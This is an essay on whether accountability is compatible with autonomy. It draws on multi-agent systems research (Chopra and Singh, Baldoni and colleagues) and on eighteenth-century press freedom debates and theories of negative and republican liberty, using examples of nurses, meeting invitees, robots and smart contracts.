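# Acting freely and answering afterwards: whether accountability is compatible with autonomy

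## What it means to act freely and answer afterwards

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one may call on the other to explain what it did, and may judge the explanation against an agreed expectation. Autonomy is a party's freedom to decide what it does, including the freedom to break a rule that applies to it. Many organisations want both. A stock exchange, for example, lets its member firms run private trading algorithms but expects them to answer for every order those algorithms send. The two may not be compatible, since a firm that knows it may be questioned later could feel less free from the start.

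Lawyers and political theorists have long dealt with this problem. It is now also a practical problem for computer scientists who design systems in which people, companies and programs interact. They call these "multi-agent systems", where an agent is anything that acts on its own decisions, or "sociotechnical systems" when they want to stress the people and organisations behind the software.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review by Kaba of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. These conceptions may differ less than that count suggests. *The Public Accountability Review* (Schillemans, 2013) examined 210 papers from six academic disciplines. Only about half defined the term, but roughly three quarters of those that did shared a common core, in which one party answers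 after the event to another that has a legitimate claim on its work. The definitions below stay within that core.

### The invitee who stays away

An example from Chopra and Singh's *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014) supplies most of the vocabulary used here. An organiser invites colleagues to a meeting through a scheduling program, and one of them accepts. The invitee is now accountable to the organiser for attending, unless the organiser says otherwise. The invitee can still stay away, since nothing in the program or the building prevents it, but the organiser may then ask why. Chopra and Singh point out that even a person who accepts with the aim of not attending is accountable.

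The invitee, who must explain, is the account-giver. The organiser, who may demand the explanation and judge it, is the account-taker. (Other authors use "accountor" and "accountee", or "actor" and "forum".) The rule that whoever accepts must attend is a norm, a statement of what one party may expect of another, which the other party can break. The account is the invitee's reply, for example that a child fell ill, and any supporting evidence. If the organiser finds the excuse poor and reprimands the invitee, the reprimand is a sanction, a term that also covers rewards.

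The norm is conditional, so a colleague who declined the invitation has nothing to explain. The organiser is the account-taker for attendance, but in the same example is also an account-giver to the employer, for not scheduling meetings before ten in the morning or after three in the afternoon and for making sure the lights are off at the end. Who answers to whom depends on the norm, and a person can be both account-taker and account-giver in one meeting.

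Not everything that people expect of each other has this force. A group may have a habit that the last person out of the room turns off the lights, but Chopra and Singh treat this as a mere expectation until something, such as an explicit declaration, raises its status. Depending on someone does not make them accountable either. The organiser may be counting on an IT operator to repair the scheduling program, but the operator has to answer for a failure only if it committed to making repairs. In each case the test is whether the disappointed party has standing to complain.

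In everyday talk about machines, an autonomous system is one that works without supervision. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, add that autonomy goes beyond intelligence and capability to include the ability to do the unexpected, in violation of the norms that apply. The invitee with the poor excuse is autonomous in this sense, but a highly capable program that cannot break a certain rule has no autonomy with respect to that rule.

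Chopra and Singh argue that only a principal can be an account-giver or an account-taker. A principal is a person or organisation that rules can bind in its own name, and it may act through software. The scheduling program does much of the arranging of the meeting, but they think it makes little sense to call the program accountable to the organiser; a principal, such as the company that operates it, has to answer. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), compare the software agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing. The business owner remains subject to the regulations and bears the consequences of breaking them, unless the accountant has violated the rules of accountancy. Cranefield and Oren instead ask what a software agent would need in order to give and demand accounts itself.

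Sanctions come after accountability and are not part of its definition. Chopra and Singh illustrate this with a nurse who must not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and who stands to lose a bonus for doing so. If accountability were only the penalty, the nurse could give the drug, lose the bonus and not have to explain, and the norm would become a choice between obeying and accepting the penalty. An accountable nurse still has to explain, and if the drug saved the patient's life, the explanation may earn the nurse a reward.

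Accountability is also separate from blame. In their 2018 paper, Chopra and Singh discuss a mortgage lender whose algorithm rejects worthy black applicants. They suppose that a regulator calls the lender to account, finds that it used no ethnic criterion, did not foresee the outcome and was not negligent, and absolves it. The example shows that a party can be accountable, and so owe an explanation, without having done wrong, though one may well doubt that a real regulator would stop there.

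### How one party calls another to account

Cranefield and Oren take from Schillemans, who himself follows the political scientists Mulgan and Bovens, a division of the process into three phases:

1. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct and performance.
2. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report and may ask for more, while the account-giver answers questions and defends what it did.
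3. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to apply a sanction, and which.

The absent invitee might write that a child was ill. The organiser might ask why the invitee didn't send a message beforehand, hear that the phone was dead, and let the matter drop.

Cranefield and Oren also give a longer, fictional example with machines. After an earthquake, a ground robot has to deliver supplies. It gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, takes another road, and runs into an unmapped obstacle. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks for an account, and the supply robot produces its path plan. When asked why it did not take the direct route, it says the rescue robot was in the way. The operator then questions the rescue robot, which reports a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and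 asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that its norms permit such a request only when its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

The judgment phase here produces no penalty. The robot had followed its norm, but the norm was a bad one for earthquakes. The operator lowers the maximum map age to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies. Cranefield and Oren therefore list remedies besides sanctions, drawn from Gibbons's work on public services: correcting the original failure, compensating those it harmed, and changing procedures to prevent it from happening again.

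The process may also never begin. A taxi driver who estimated a trip of 20 to 30 minutes and took 25 has given the passenger no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible. If the taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late, the passenger has grounds to complain but must still decide whether doing so is worth the time and effort. A passenger who missed an expensive flight will probably decide that it is. Being accountable therefore means being open to a demand for an explanation, even if nobody makes one.

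### Responsibility before, accountability after

In ordinary speech "responsible" and "accountable" are near synonyms. *Computational Accountability* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2016) separates them by time. Responsibility concerns the future, and an agent can be made responsible for a task only if it is judged in advance to be able to influence the result. Accountability concerns the past and requires an analysis of how a result came about. Until the meeting takes place, an invitee who has accepted is responsible for attending, and afterwards the invitee is accountable for having come or not. Chopra and Singh call the invitee accountable from the moment of acceptance, which fairly describes the standing relation between invitee and organiser, but the organiser has nothing to ask about until the meeting has happened.

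People also use "responsible" about past events, as when they ask who was responsible for an accident. It then means that someone's conduct caused the result, which is still not the same as accountability. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, in which a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty between two strangers may be responsible for their eventual marriage, but nobody will ever call that passenger to account for it.

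The main authors disagree about whether accountability requires causation. Baldoni and colleagues hold that the account-giver's action or inaction must in some way have brought the situation about. Chopra and Singh argue that a customer can make a network provider answer for a lost connection even if an outside attacker caused it. Much of the disagreement arises because they consider different stages of the process. Chopra and Singh ask whom the customer may approach for an explanation, while Baldoni and colleagues ask whom whoever judges the case should find at fault.

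A story from Baldoni and colleagues shows why it helps to keep the two apart. Ted agrees to paint a white room white for Jim at a fixed price. Bill, who lost the job to Ted, comes in at night and paints the walls black, so Ted would need twice the paint. Jim may have left the door unlocked. Baldoni and colleagues offer this as a hard case for any program that has to settle who is accountable, since Bill has no agreement with anybody. The case is much easier if the question is only who owes Jim an explanation. Ted owes him one, and he has a good explanation in what Bill did to the walls.

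### A locked door and a "no entry" sign

A lock keeps anyone without a key out of a room. This is regimentation, which means building a system so that nobody can carry out the forbidden act. A "no entry" sign is an example of regulation, which means stating a norm and leaving the agent to decide whether to comply. A passer-by who hears a cry for help can go in despite the sign and explain later.

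Noriega and colleagues, who credit Jones and Sergot with introducing the distinction into research on multi-agent systems, illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account never goes overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank can only regulate that behaviour. A constraint that agents are unable to violate leaves them with no violations to explain, and Noriega and colleagues say it looks less like a norm than like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy.

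Most systems combine the two methods. A scheduling program could reject every booking before ten in the morning, so the organiser would have no choice about early meetings and no breach to answer for. But the program could not make the invitee attend. Similarly, a marketplace can control what its website displays but cannot force a seller to ship the goods. Chopra and Singh regard the trade-off between the two methods as a central design problem.

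Some authors contrast regimentation with "enforcement" or "sanctioning" rather than with regulation. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the example of a passenger who ought to buy a ticket before boarding a train. The passenger can board without one, and a guard may later impose a fine. According to *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), regimentation reduces agents' autonomy, while sanctions preserve it, even though an agent that violates a norm ends up with fewer resources. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) makes the same distinction. Regulation, as used here, is the broader term, because an account-taker can ask for an explanation without having any penalty to impose.

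### The claim and its authors

The claim that accountability is compatible with autonomy means that an accountable agent can still break any norm for which it is accountable. If it does, the account-taker may call on it to explain itself, but only after it has acted.

Chopra and Singh made the claim in 2014, writing that a principal "can violate any expectation for which it is accountable". Their version is cautious. Just before it, they write that a system needs a balance between autonomy and accountability to avoid both chaos and tyranny, which suggests that more of one can sometimes mean less of the other.

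Baldoni and colleagues adopted the claim, crediting Chopra and Singh, in a paper they presented at a workshop in Genoa on 28 November 2016. They left out the remark about balance and made the claim stronger, saying that an accountable agent has "complete freedom" to do as it chooses and may have to account for its actions later. In *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) argued that accountability places no restrictions on what agents do next because it is concerned only with how they have acted.

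## The case that answering afterwards leaves the choice free

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for compatibility is short:

1. An agent is autonomous with respect to a norm if it can either comply with the norm or break it.
2. Making an agent accountable for a norm gives an account-taker standing to ask how the agent acted and to judge the answer.
3. Giving someone that standing does not take away any act that the agent could otherwise perform.
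4. Therefore an agent that becomes accountable for a norm remains as autonomous with respect to that norm as it was before.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the definitions of autonomy and accountability, so the dispute is mostly about premise 3. Its supporters give two separate arguments for it.

The timing argument, made by Baldoni and colleagues in 2018, is that accountability concerns only past acts and so does not restrict future ones. An organiser who asks an invitee on Tuesday why they were absent on Monday cannot, by asking, have forced them to attend. Political theorists also place accountability after the act. Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish it from checks and balances, which require officials to get other people's cooperation before they act and so prevent them from overstepping a boundary. Accountability mechanisms, they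 write, "always operate after the fact".

The violability argument comes from Chopra and Singh, who hold that an agent can break any expectation for which it is accountable. The invitee can stay at home because accepting the invitation created no mechanism that compels attendance. This reason does not depend on timing. Baldoni and colleagues state both arguments in consecutive sentences, so they look like one, but either can fail without the other.

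### Options removed and options kept

A simple model makes both arguments easier to check. Let A be the set of acts open to an agent, and suppose that a norm forbids one of them, f. A designer can regiment the norm, which removes f and leaves the agent with A \ {f}. The designer can instead rely on accountability, which leaves A unchanged but obliges an agent that does f to explain it to the account-taker on request.

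A design can combine prevention with accountability. Chopra and Singh imagine rules for driverless cars under which the manufacturer installs a device that safely disables any car driven for more than an hour without a roadworthiness certificate. The owner can override the device by declaring an emergency. This restores the option to keep driving, but the owner may later have to justify the declaration.

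Singh and Chopra (2018), in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications*, apply the same distinction to commercial agreements. A blockchain is a shared ledger designed so that no single party can rewrite it, and a smart contract is a program on it that carries out an agreement automatically once certain conditions hold. Nick Szabo, who originated the idea of smart contracts, compared them to vending machines. Neither party can override a smart contract once it has been launched. Singh and Chopra propose replacing it with a "compact", a formal statement of what each party may expect of the other. Software compares the events on the ledger with the compact to work out whether the parties have satisfied it, violated it or still have time to perform. The software only informs the parties of the result, so either can still break the agreement.

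If the ledger records events automatically and permanently, however, an agent can still do f but can no longer do it without leaving a record. The "complete freedom" that Baldoni and colleagues ascribed to accountable agents in 2016 is therefore an overstatement for any system with automatic records. The narrower conclusion above still holds, because the agent can still break the norm.

Programmers can also build the difference into the way a software agent reasons. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), the agent considers every available plan, including plans that violate norms, and gives each an overall utility based on its actions and the norms it follows or violates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent values saving a patient at 100 and counts 30 against breaking a rule. A plan that breaks the rule and saves the patient scores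 70. A plan that obeys the rule and loses the patient scores 0, so the agent breaks the rule. If the programmer had removed every forbidden plan beforehand, the agent could have considered only the second plan. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) criticise agent designs that restrict the choice of plans in this way for limiting autonomy more than the norms alone require.

### Taking a norm on and fulfilling it

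Agents may also have some say in which norms apply to them. Baldoni and colleagues call an agent "norm-autonomous" if it decides for itself whether to take on a norm and then whether to fulfil it, citing *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998) by Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum.

Their main example is the commitment, a norm by which one party binds itself to another to bring something about if a stated condition holds. Ted, the painter whose rival blackened the walls, bound himself when he took the job, which he could have declined. Once the walls were black, he had to choose again. In one ending, he pays for the extra paint and finishes the room at the agreed price because he values keeping the contract more than the money. He could also have refused and explained himself to Jim.

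Not every norm offers both freedoms. In Chopra and Singh's framework, a person joins an organisation by adopting a role and accepts the norms that come with it, usually as a package. A nurse can turn down a job but can hardly negotiate the rules on controlled drugs. Organisations can widen the first freedom somewhat. *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, a later version of Chopra and Singh's 2014 paper, proposes that a hospital give its employees the power to decline assignments above their capacity. But legal rules, such as those protecting patients' privacy, bind people who never agreed to them. A general case for compatibility therefore has to rest on the second freedom, to break a norm that already applies.

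### The nurse and the prescription

In the example of the nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a prescription, suppose the patient's heart stops and no physician is within reach. If the hospital keeps its drugs in a cabinet that opens only for a valid prescription, the nurse can only wait. If the cabinet is an ordinary one and the rule is only a norm, the nurse can also choose to give the drug. Suppose the nurse does, and the patient lives. The hospital then asks why there was no prescription, and the nurse's explanation affects how it responds to the violation but does not cancel it.

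The locked cabinet resembles role-based access control, a common security method in which software admits or refuses users according to their role. Chopra and Singh criticise this method because it reduces a relationship between people to a check on an attribute, and because the user cannot override a refusal when circumstances change. They would rather have a person or organisation decide on each request and answer for the decision. If the patient dies while the cabinet is locked, the nurse has no violation to explain, although the hospital may have to explain why it installed a cabinet with no emergency release.

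Chopra and Singh use the nurse mainly to argue against a rival definition. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, by Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, proposes accountability as a way of securing information systems and defines it formally. Chopra and Singh read the paper as equating accountability with the loss a party suffers for failing to act as expected. For the nurse, that loss would be the bonus.

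Their first objection is that a penalty alone would turn the norm into a choice between obeying and paying. Two versions of the rule make the point exact:

- N: do not give the drug without a prescription.
- N′: do not give the drug without a prescription, or else give up the bonus.

N forbids nurses to give the drug without a prescription, while N′ forbids it only if they keep the bonus. Since a duty to explain arises when someone breaks a norm, a nurse who gives up the bonus has no such duty under N′, even if she gave the drug for a bad reason.

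This objection succeeds against N′, but Chopra and Singh themselves describe how penalties and accountability can coexist. In their example, one norm requires a hospital's charge nurses, who run its wards, to mark clean beds as available, and a second commits the hospital to demoting any charge nurse who fails to do so. Because the norms are separate, a demoted nurse has still broken the first one and still owes an explanation. People may come to treat even a separate fine as a price, but whether they do has to be settled by evidence rather than by the wording of the rule.

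The second objection is about probability. The nurse may know from the patient's condition that nobody will impose a penalty. The expected loss is then zero however large the bonus is, so a definition based on expected loss would imply that the nurse is not accountable. Yet the hospital can still ask what happened to the drug, and has good reason to.

Chopra and Singh's third objection, that sanctions lie outside the definition of accountability, has less support than their citations suggest. They cite the published version of Grant and Keohane's paper, but Grant and Keohane list sanctioning as a function of accountability mechanisms, along with exposing actions to view and judging them. Schillemans's third phase also includes deciding whether to sanction. Chopra and Singh have in effect chosen a narrower definition, which is useful because the hospital can hear the nurse's account, accept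 it and impose no sanction, and few people would then say that the nurse had not been accountable.

Singh and Chopra's variant of the example shows how a system might keep the steps separate. A hospital forbids a nurse to share a patient's data without consent, but the nurse shares it with a cardiologist during an emergency in which the patient cannot consent. Software can establish from the recorded events that the nurse violated the prohibition, but not that the nurse did wrong. The hospital has separately made a commitment to the patient to investigate any sharing without consent, and the violation activates that commitment. The hospital fulfils it by investigating, whether it then rewards or penalises the nurse.

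### Knowing who did it

Many computer scientists use "accountability" to mean traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action. A good log on a drug cabinet, for example, would record which nurse removed which dose and when. Chopra and Singh agree that traceability helps a great deal when one party calls another to account, but they argue that accountability can exist without it and requires more than it.

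To show that it is not necessary, they describe a patient whose records leak from a hospital. The patient can demand an explanation from the hospital even if the attacker is untraceable or the cause was an equipment failure, because the hospital owed the patient confidentiality. In their 2014 paper they note that even if a nurse leaked the records, the patient may hold the hospital accountable and not the nurse.

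To show that traceability is not sufficient, they suppose that Alice gets Bob to carry out a forbidden act for her. The log correctly names Bob, but Alice remains accountable for the norms she violated and may face a harsher sanction for acting in bad faith. This example mainly shows that a correct log can point to the wrong person. A simpler reason traceability is insufficient is that a list of who did what contains no norms. Nobody could work out from the cabinet's log alone that the nurse needed a prescription or who is entitled to ask about it.

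The claim that traceability is unnecessary needs some qualification, because Chopra and Singh also write that accountability is meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe the thing in question. For example, a stock exchange that requires its members to test their trading systems must be able to demand the details of the tests. The two statements are consistent if the account-taker needs to observe whether the account-giver met the norm but does not need to know who acted. The patient must be able to find out that the records leaked, but need not know who leaked them. Even so, a hospital that cannot trace a leak can explain little about it, so in practice the quality of an account depends heavily on traceability.

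### Broken promises and better rules

One reason Chopra and Singh give for wanting agents to have the option of breaking norms concerns trust. Bob is accountable to Alice for not sharing her data. If he shares it to save her life, she may trust him more, but not if he shares it as gossip. In the later version, a physician misses a routine appointment. The patient may trust the physician less at first, then more after learning that the physician was treating another patient in an emergency.

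Elsewhere, Singh and Chopra give the more conventional rule that violating a norm lowers trust that a party will follow similar norms, and satisfying it raises that trust. The examples fit this rule if it describes the patient's judgment before hearing the physician's explanation. In both stories the act is the same whether the motive was good or bad, so the patient and Alice can tell which it was only from the explanation. The change in trust also depends on the party having been able to act differently. If Bob's software had made sharing impossible, Alice would have learned nothing about Bob from her data staying private. These cases are invented, though, and Chopra and Singh don't measure how often an explanation restores or increases trust.

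Their other answer is that innovation presupposes a willingness to deviate from norms. In the process they describe, someone breaks a norm and explains why. Those who govern the system see that the forbidden behaviour served the system's values better than the norm did, and they change the norm, which may even require the behaviour it used to forbid. They point to norms on slavery, women's rights and gay rights that have changed over the last two centuries, and argue that there would be less room for such change if all agents were constrained to be ethical in the same way. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, similarly require individual software agents to respect the applicable norms but deviate from them when blind compliance may lead to worse outcomes.

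In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million from the DAO, a venture fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, by exploiting a flaw in its code. Singh and Chopra recount that a large share of Ethereum's users then agreed to continue the ledger from an earlier point, which discarded legitimate transactions along with the theft. The contract gave nobody the option to deviate from its code by stopping the payments and justifying the decision later, so the users could undo them only by abandoning part of a ledger that was supposed to be permanent.

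An explanation for breaking a norm can reveal that the norm is a bad one, but people also break good norms for their own convenience. Abraham and Reddy studied how departments coordinated patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital, and Chopra and Singh use their findings as a case study. Nurses close to the end of a shift sometimes failed to report free beds in order to avoid an hour of cumbersome work. In the same hospital, patients arrived from the emergency department with incomplete laboratory work. Chopra and Singh regard overwork as a legitimate excuse for the incomplete laboratory work, and in response they proposed letting employees decline assignments above their capacity. For the unreported beds, they proposed only to make the receiving department accountable to the hospital, and they acknowledged that this would not guarantee compliance.

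### Whether the conclusion follows

The violability argument depends on whether someone can stop the act, not on when the explanation takes place. Suppose the hospital required the nurse to phone a supervisor and explain before giving an unprescribed drug. If the supervisor could judge the explanation but not refuse, the nurse would be answering in advance and could still give the drug. If the supervisor could refuse and keep the cabinet locked, the nurse would lose that option.

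The argument is secure partly because it is nearly true by definition. A norm is a rule that an agent can break, so an agent that is accountable for a norm can break it. The argument is still useful for testing designs. If a company says its software agents are accountable for a rule but they cannot break it, the company has regimented the rule rather than made the agents accountable for it.

The timing argument is weaker. A hearing cannot change what an agent was able to do before it. But Baldoni and colleagues conclude that accountability places no restrictions on future actions, and a hearing about one act can restrict later ones. Chopra and Singh mention that an organisation may punish a violation by cancelling a principal's membership, and a firm expelled from a stock exchange can no longer trade there. Chopra and Singh can reply that expulsion is a sanction and that sanctions are separate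 from accountability. Baldoni and colleagues cannot easily say the same, because both their papers describe sanctions or rewards as the last stage of the accountability process. They leave sanctions out of the software they build, but only because sanctions vary too much from one domain to another.

The timing argument also does not cover the period before the act. The invitee accepts on Friday, stays away on Monday and faces questions on Tuesday. Tuesday's questions cannot affect Monday's choice, but the invitee has known since Friday that the organiser may ask them, and still knows it when deciding whether to go. Baldoni and colleagues seem to recognise this in the introduction to the same 2018 paper, where they write that in decision making accountability "constrains the set of acceptable alternatives".

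In the model, the set of possible acts stays the same while the set of acceptable ones shrinks. With 30 counted against breaking the rule, the software agent with the invented numbers broke it and saved the patient. If the agent expected a much harsher hearing and counted 130, the same plan would score −30, and the agent would obey the rule and let the patient die. It has the same two plans in both cases, so by the definition in premise 1 it is equally autonomous in both. Anyone who thinks a sufficiently frightening hearing can make an agent less free has to reject that definition.

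## The case that expecting to answer already limits the choice

Critics of compatibility object that expecting a hearing can deter a person from acting. Lawyers and politicians argued over the same point in eighteenth-century debates about freedom of the press.

### Blackstone and Madison on the press

English printers once needed a licenser's approval to publish. Licensing had ended by the time the jurist William Blackstone described the law in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), but the courts could still punish a writer for libel, which Blackstone defined as a malicious defamation made public to provoke its target or expose them to hatred. Truth was no defence in a criminal trial. The penalty was a fine and whatever corporal punishment the court chose.

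Blackstone saw no conflict between these prosecutions and a free press. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", and anyone who publishes something illegal must take the consequences. He thought that individuals kept their free will because the law punished only its abuse. Computer scientists applied the same timing argument to software agents more than two centuries later.

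Supporters of licensing had said that it was necessary to prevent daily abuse of the press. Blackstone answered that timely prosecutions would make it unnecessary. But prosecutions can replace licensing only if writers expect them and hold back. He therefore relied on fear of punishment to restrain writers he called free.

In 1798 the United States Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false, scandalous and malicious writings against the government, Congress or the president with intent to defame them. The maximum penalty was a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Act's supporters argued that the constitutional guarantee of a free press ruled out only restraint before publication. They added that the Act enlarged the freedom of the press, since accused writers could now escape punishment by proving that their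 writings were true.

James Madison argued in his *Report on the Virginia Resolutions* (1800) that a law punishing publications would have "a similar effect" to one authorising previous restraint. It would be "a mockery", he wrote, to forbid laws that prevent publication and then allow laws that punish it. He also thought that the defence of truth gave writers little protection. Even those with the facts on their side had the trouble of proving them formally in court, and nobody can prove an opinion or a conjecture that way. Having to answer can therefore burden even writers who are later acquitted, because they too must go through a trial.

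Madison called the effects of the two laws "similar", but they do differ. A writer willing to go to prison can still publish a pamphlet under a law that punishes publication, but not if a licenser is holding the only manuscript. The effect of penalties also depends on enforcement. Madison observed that the press in probably every state had criticised public figures more freely than the common law strictly allowed. The existing penalties had not silenced it, but he feared a Sedition Act "uniformly enforced".

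Blackstone's definition remains influential in American law. The US Supreme Court quoted it in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and said that people generally considered preventing previous restraints to be the chief purpose of the guarantee. The guarantee could therefore have other purposes too, including the one Madison had in mind.

Madison wanted members of Congress to be accountable to the voters at elections, and the president to be open to impeachment as well. He objected that the Sedition Act let officials, who were supposed to give account, prosecute the people entitled to judge them. Two elections for the entire House of Representatives took place while the Act was in force.

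### Accountability as a means of control

Madison expected public criticism to control officials, and political theorists have often explained the purpose of accountability in the same way. Cranefield and Oren quote Mulgan, who wrote that superiors call subordinates to account, and penalise them if necessary, as a "means of bringing them under control". Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, places accountability among the methods of limiting power, along with violence, economic pressure and public shame. For Lindberg, the idea is perhaps best captured by Jeremy Bentham's principle that people behave better the more strictly they are watched.

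Cranefield and Oren take an early example, ancient Athens, from Day and Klein's history of public accountability. Ten times a year, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly and win a vote of confidence. An official who lost could face a jury trial, and the possible penalties included exile and death. One of the procedure's main purposes was presumably to make officials think about the next assembly while they were still deciding what to do.

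Grant and Keohane say that accountability always operates after the fact, which seems to support the timing argument. They also accept that it has effects beforehand, because the powerful may refrain from abusing their positions when they anticipate sanctions. In their examples from the US Constitution, a president's veto is a check because it can stop a bill from becoming law, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it follows what the president has already done. But a president who expects to be impeached for an act may decide against it.

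Some psychologists define accountability solely by a person's expectation of having to answer for their actions. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) cites a survey by Hall and colleagues of research on "felt accountability", a person's belief that a third party may evaluate what they do. By this definition, a person can be fully accountable before they act, even if no hearing ever follows.

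In their 2018 paper, Baldoni and colleagues give mixed answers on whether accountability restricts an agent, but they do describe it as a mechanism by which entities "constrain one another's behavior". They consider this constraint useful because it leads members of an organisation to base decisions on more than their private beliefs, goals and dispositions.

These authors show that influence on the choice is a large part of why people set up accountability, so its defenders cannot dismiss it as a side effect. But someone can influence a choice without removing it. Mulgan, in *'Accountability'* (2000), warns against stretching the word to cover institutions that control officials without calling them to account, so he treats calling to account as a means of control. In Lindberg's timeline, the account-giver receives the power to decide, uses it at its own discretion, and only afterwards has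 to explain the decision if the account-taker asks. If an official drops a corrupt plan because she could not have explained it, she has changed her mind, but whether she was less free depends on what freedom is.

### Whether a threat removes an option

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. The strictest version goes back to Thomas Hobbes and recognises only physical obstacles. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) names Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as philosophers who have developed it. All three hold that people are free to the extent that nothing physically prevents them from moving their bodies in various ways, but they differ about threats.

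Steiner argues that a threat affects how much a person wants to do something, not whether the person can do it. A victim who hears "your money or your life" can still keep the money. A generous offer also changes what people want, yet few would say it makes them unfree to refuse. If Steiner is right, the prospect of a hearing does not reduce an agent's freedom, however frightening the hearing is.

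Carter and Kramer agree that the victim can keep the money. But they measure freedom by the combinations of things a person can do, and the robber has made it impossible to both keep the money and go on living. The victim is as free as before to keep the money but has less freedom overall.

The same calculation works for the nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a prescription. Suppose that she has a bonus, which she can hand back whenever she likes. She can give the drug or withhold it, explain herself or stay silent, and keep the bonus or give it up, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table compares four arrangements:

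- **No questions:** nobody may ask the nurse for an explanation.
- **Silence penalised:** the hospital takes the bonus if the nurse gives the drug and then refuses to explain.
- **Act penalised:** the hospital takes the bonus if the nurse gives the drug, whatever she says about it.
- **Locked cabinet:** the nurse cannot get at the drug.

For now, the penalties are certain.

| Combination | No questions | Silence penalised | Act penalised | Locked cabinet |
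|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, stay silent, keep the bonus | open | closed | closed | closed |
| Give the drug, explain, keep the bonus | open | open | closed | closed |
| Give the drug, stay silent, give up the bonus | open | open | open | closed |
| Give the drug, explain, give up the bonus | open | open | open | closed |
| The four combinations in which she withholds the drug | open | open | open | open |
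| Total open | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

On Steiner's view, only the locked cabinet makes the nurse less free. Carter and Kramer would agree that only the locked cabinet makes her unfree to give the drug, but they would also say that she loses some overall freedom when the hospital penalises silence, and more when it penalises the act. Counting every combination equally is crude, since some matter much more than others, but the ranking doesn't depend on the weights, because each arrangement rules out every combination that the one to its left rules out, and at least one more.

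Lindberg makes the same distinction between penalising silence and penalising the act. He argues that accountability requires only a right to sanction someone who fails to inform or explain, and that a right to sanction the decision itself is optional. His example is the ombudsman, an official who monitors public bodies and typically can't penalise them for their decisions, but can go to court if one refuses to explain. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that definitions of accountability disagree about which of these rights the account-taker needs. If the hospital penalises only silence, the nurse can save the patient, explain what she did and keep her bonus.

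If the nurse has a duty to explain but faces no penalty for silence, all eight combinations remain open to her, because she can still physically refuse to answer. But she can no longer give the drug and stay silent without breaking a further norm. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, treats this loss separately by distinguishing physical liberty from "deontic" liberty, which a person has when no duty forbids the act. Chopra and Singh leave sanctions out of their definition of accountability, so they can say that accountability by itself takes no physical freedom from the nurse. Lindberg would answer that this is hardly accountability, since people who face no sanction for silence explain only as much as they like.

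Penalties are seldom certain, so Carter and Kramer take into account the probability that someone will close an option. If the hospital carries out its threat with probability p, the expected number of open combinations is 8 − p when it penalises silence and 8 − 2p when it penalises the act. With p at 0.1, the numbers are 7.9 and 7.8, so by this measure a rarely enforced penalty reduces the nurse's freedom only slightly. This fits Madison's observation that the press had little to fear from laws that officials seldom used.

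An example from Baldoni and colleagues makes their own position harder to hold. They say that nobody would hold a bank teller accountable for handing over money during a robbery, because the teller had no control over the situation. Yet the teller could physically have refused. Baldoni and colleagues therefore treat the robber's threat as removing the teller's control, while they say that an agent who expects to have to account for an action is still free to choose.

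They could defend both statements by saying that a robber has no right to make his demand, whereas an account-taker does. This is a better defence than saying that a robber's threat is more severe than a hearing, because an Athenian official could face death too, so on that view severe enough accountability would remove control in the same way. The better defence moves the argument from the size of the penalty to the kind of power that one party holds over the other.

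### A kind account-taker with unlimited discretion

Philip Pettit, who elsewhere describes freedom as fitness to be held responsible, is the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom. Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, sums up republican freedom as the absence of interpersonal domination. Its supporters often illustrate it with a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do a great deal, but only as long as the master allows it. For Pettit, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere with him as he pleases, with nothing to make him respect the other's interests, even if he never uses that power.

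An account-taker can hold power of this kind. Imagine a ward manager who may question the nurses about anything, decides afterwards what counted as misconduct, and sets the penalty without appeal. The manager is fond of the nurses and has never penalised one. If the chance of a penalty is zero, all eight combinations are open to every nurse. The nurses are still unfree by Pettit's test, because they keep their bonuses only through the manager's goodwill. They also have a reason to flatter the manager and keep quiet about anything the manager might find annoying.

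Carter and Kramer answer that if the manager's mood could change, the chance of a penalty is above zero, and their measure already includes it. If the nurses have to flatter the manager to stay safe, they can no longer both speak frankly and keep the bonus, and the measure includes that too. In the remaining case, where the manager would never penalise anyone, whatever they said, Carter and Kramer see no loss of freedom, although they can still object to the arrangement on other grounds.

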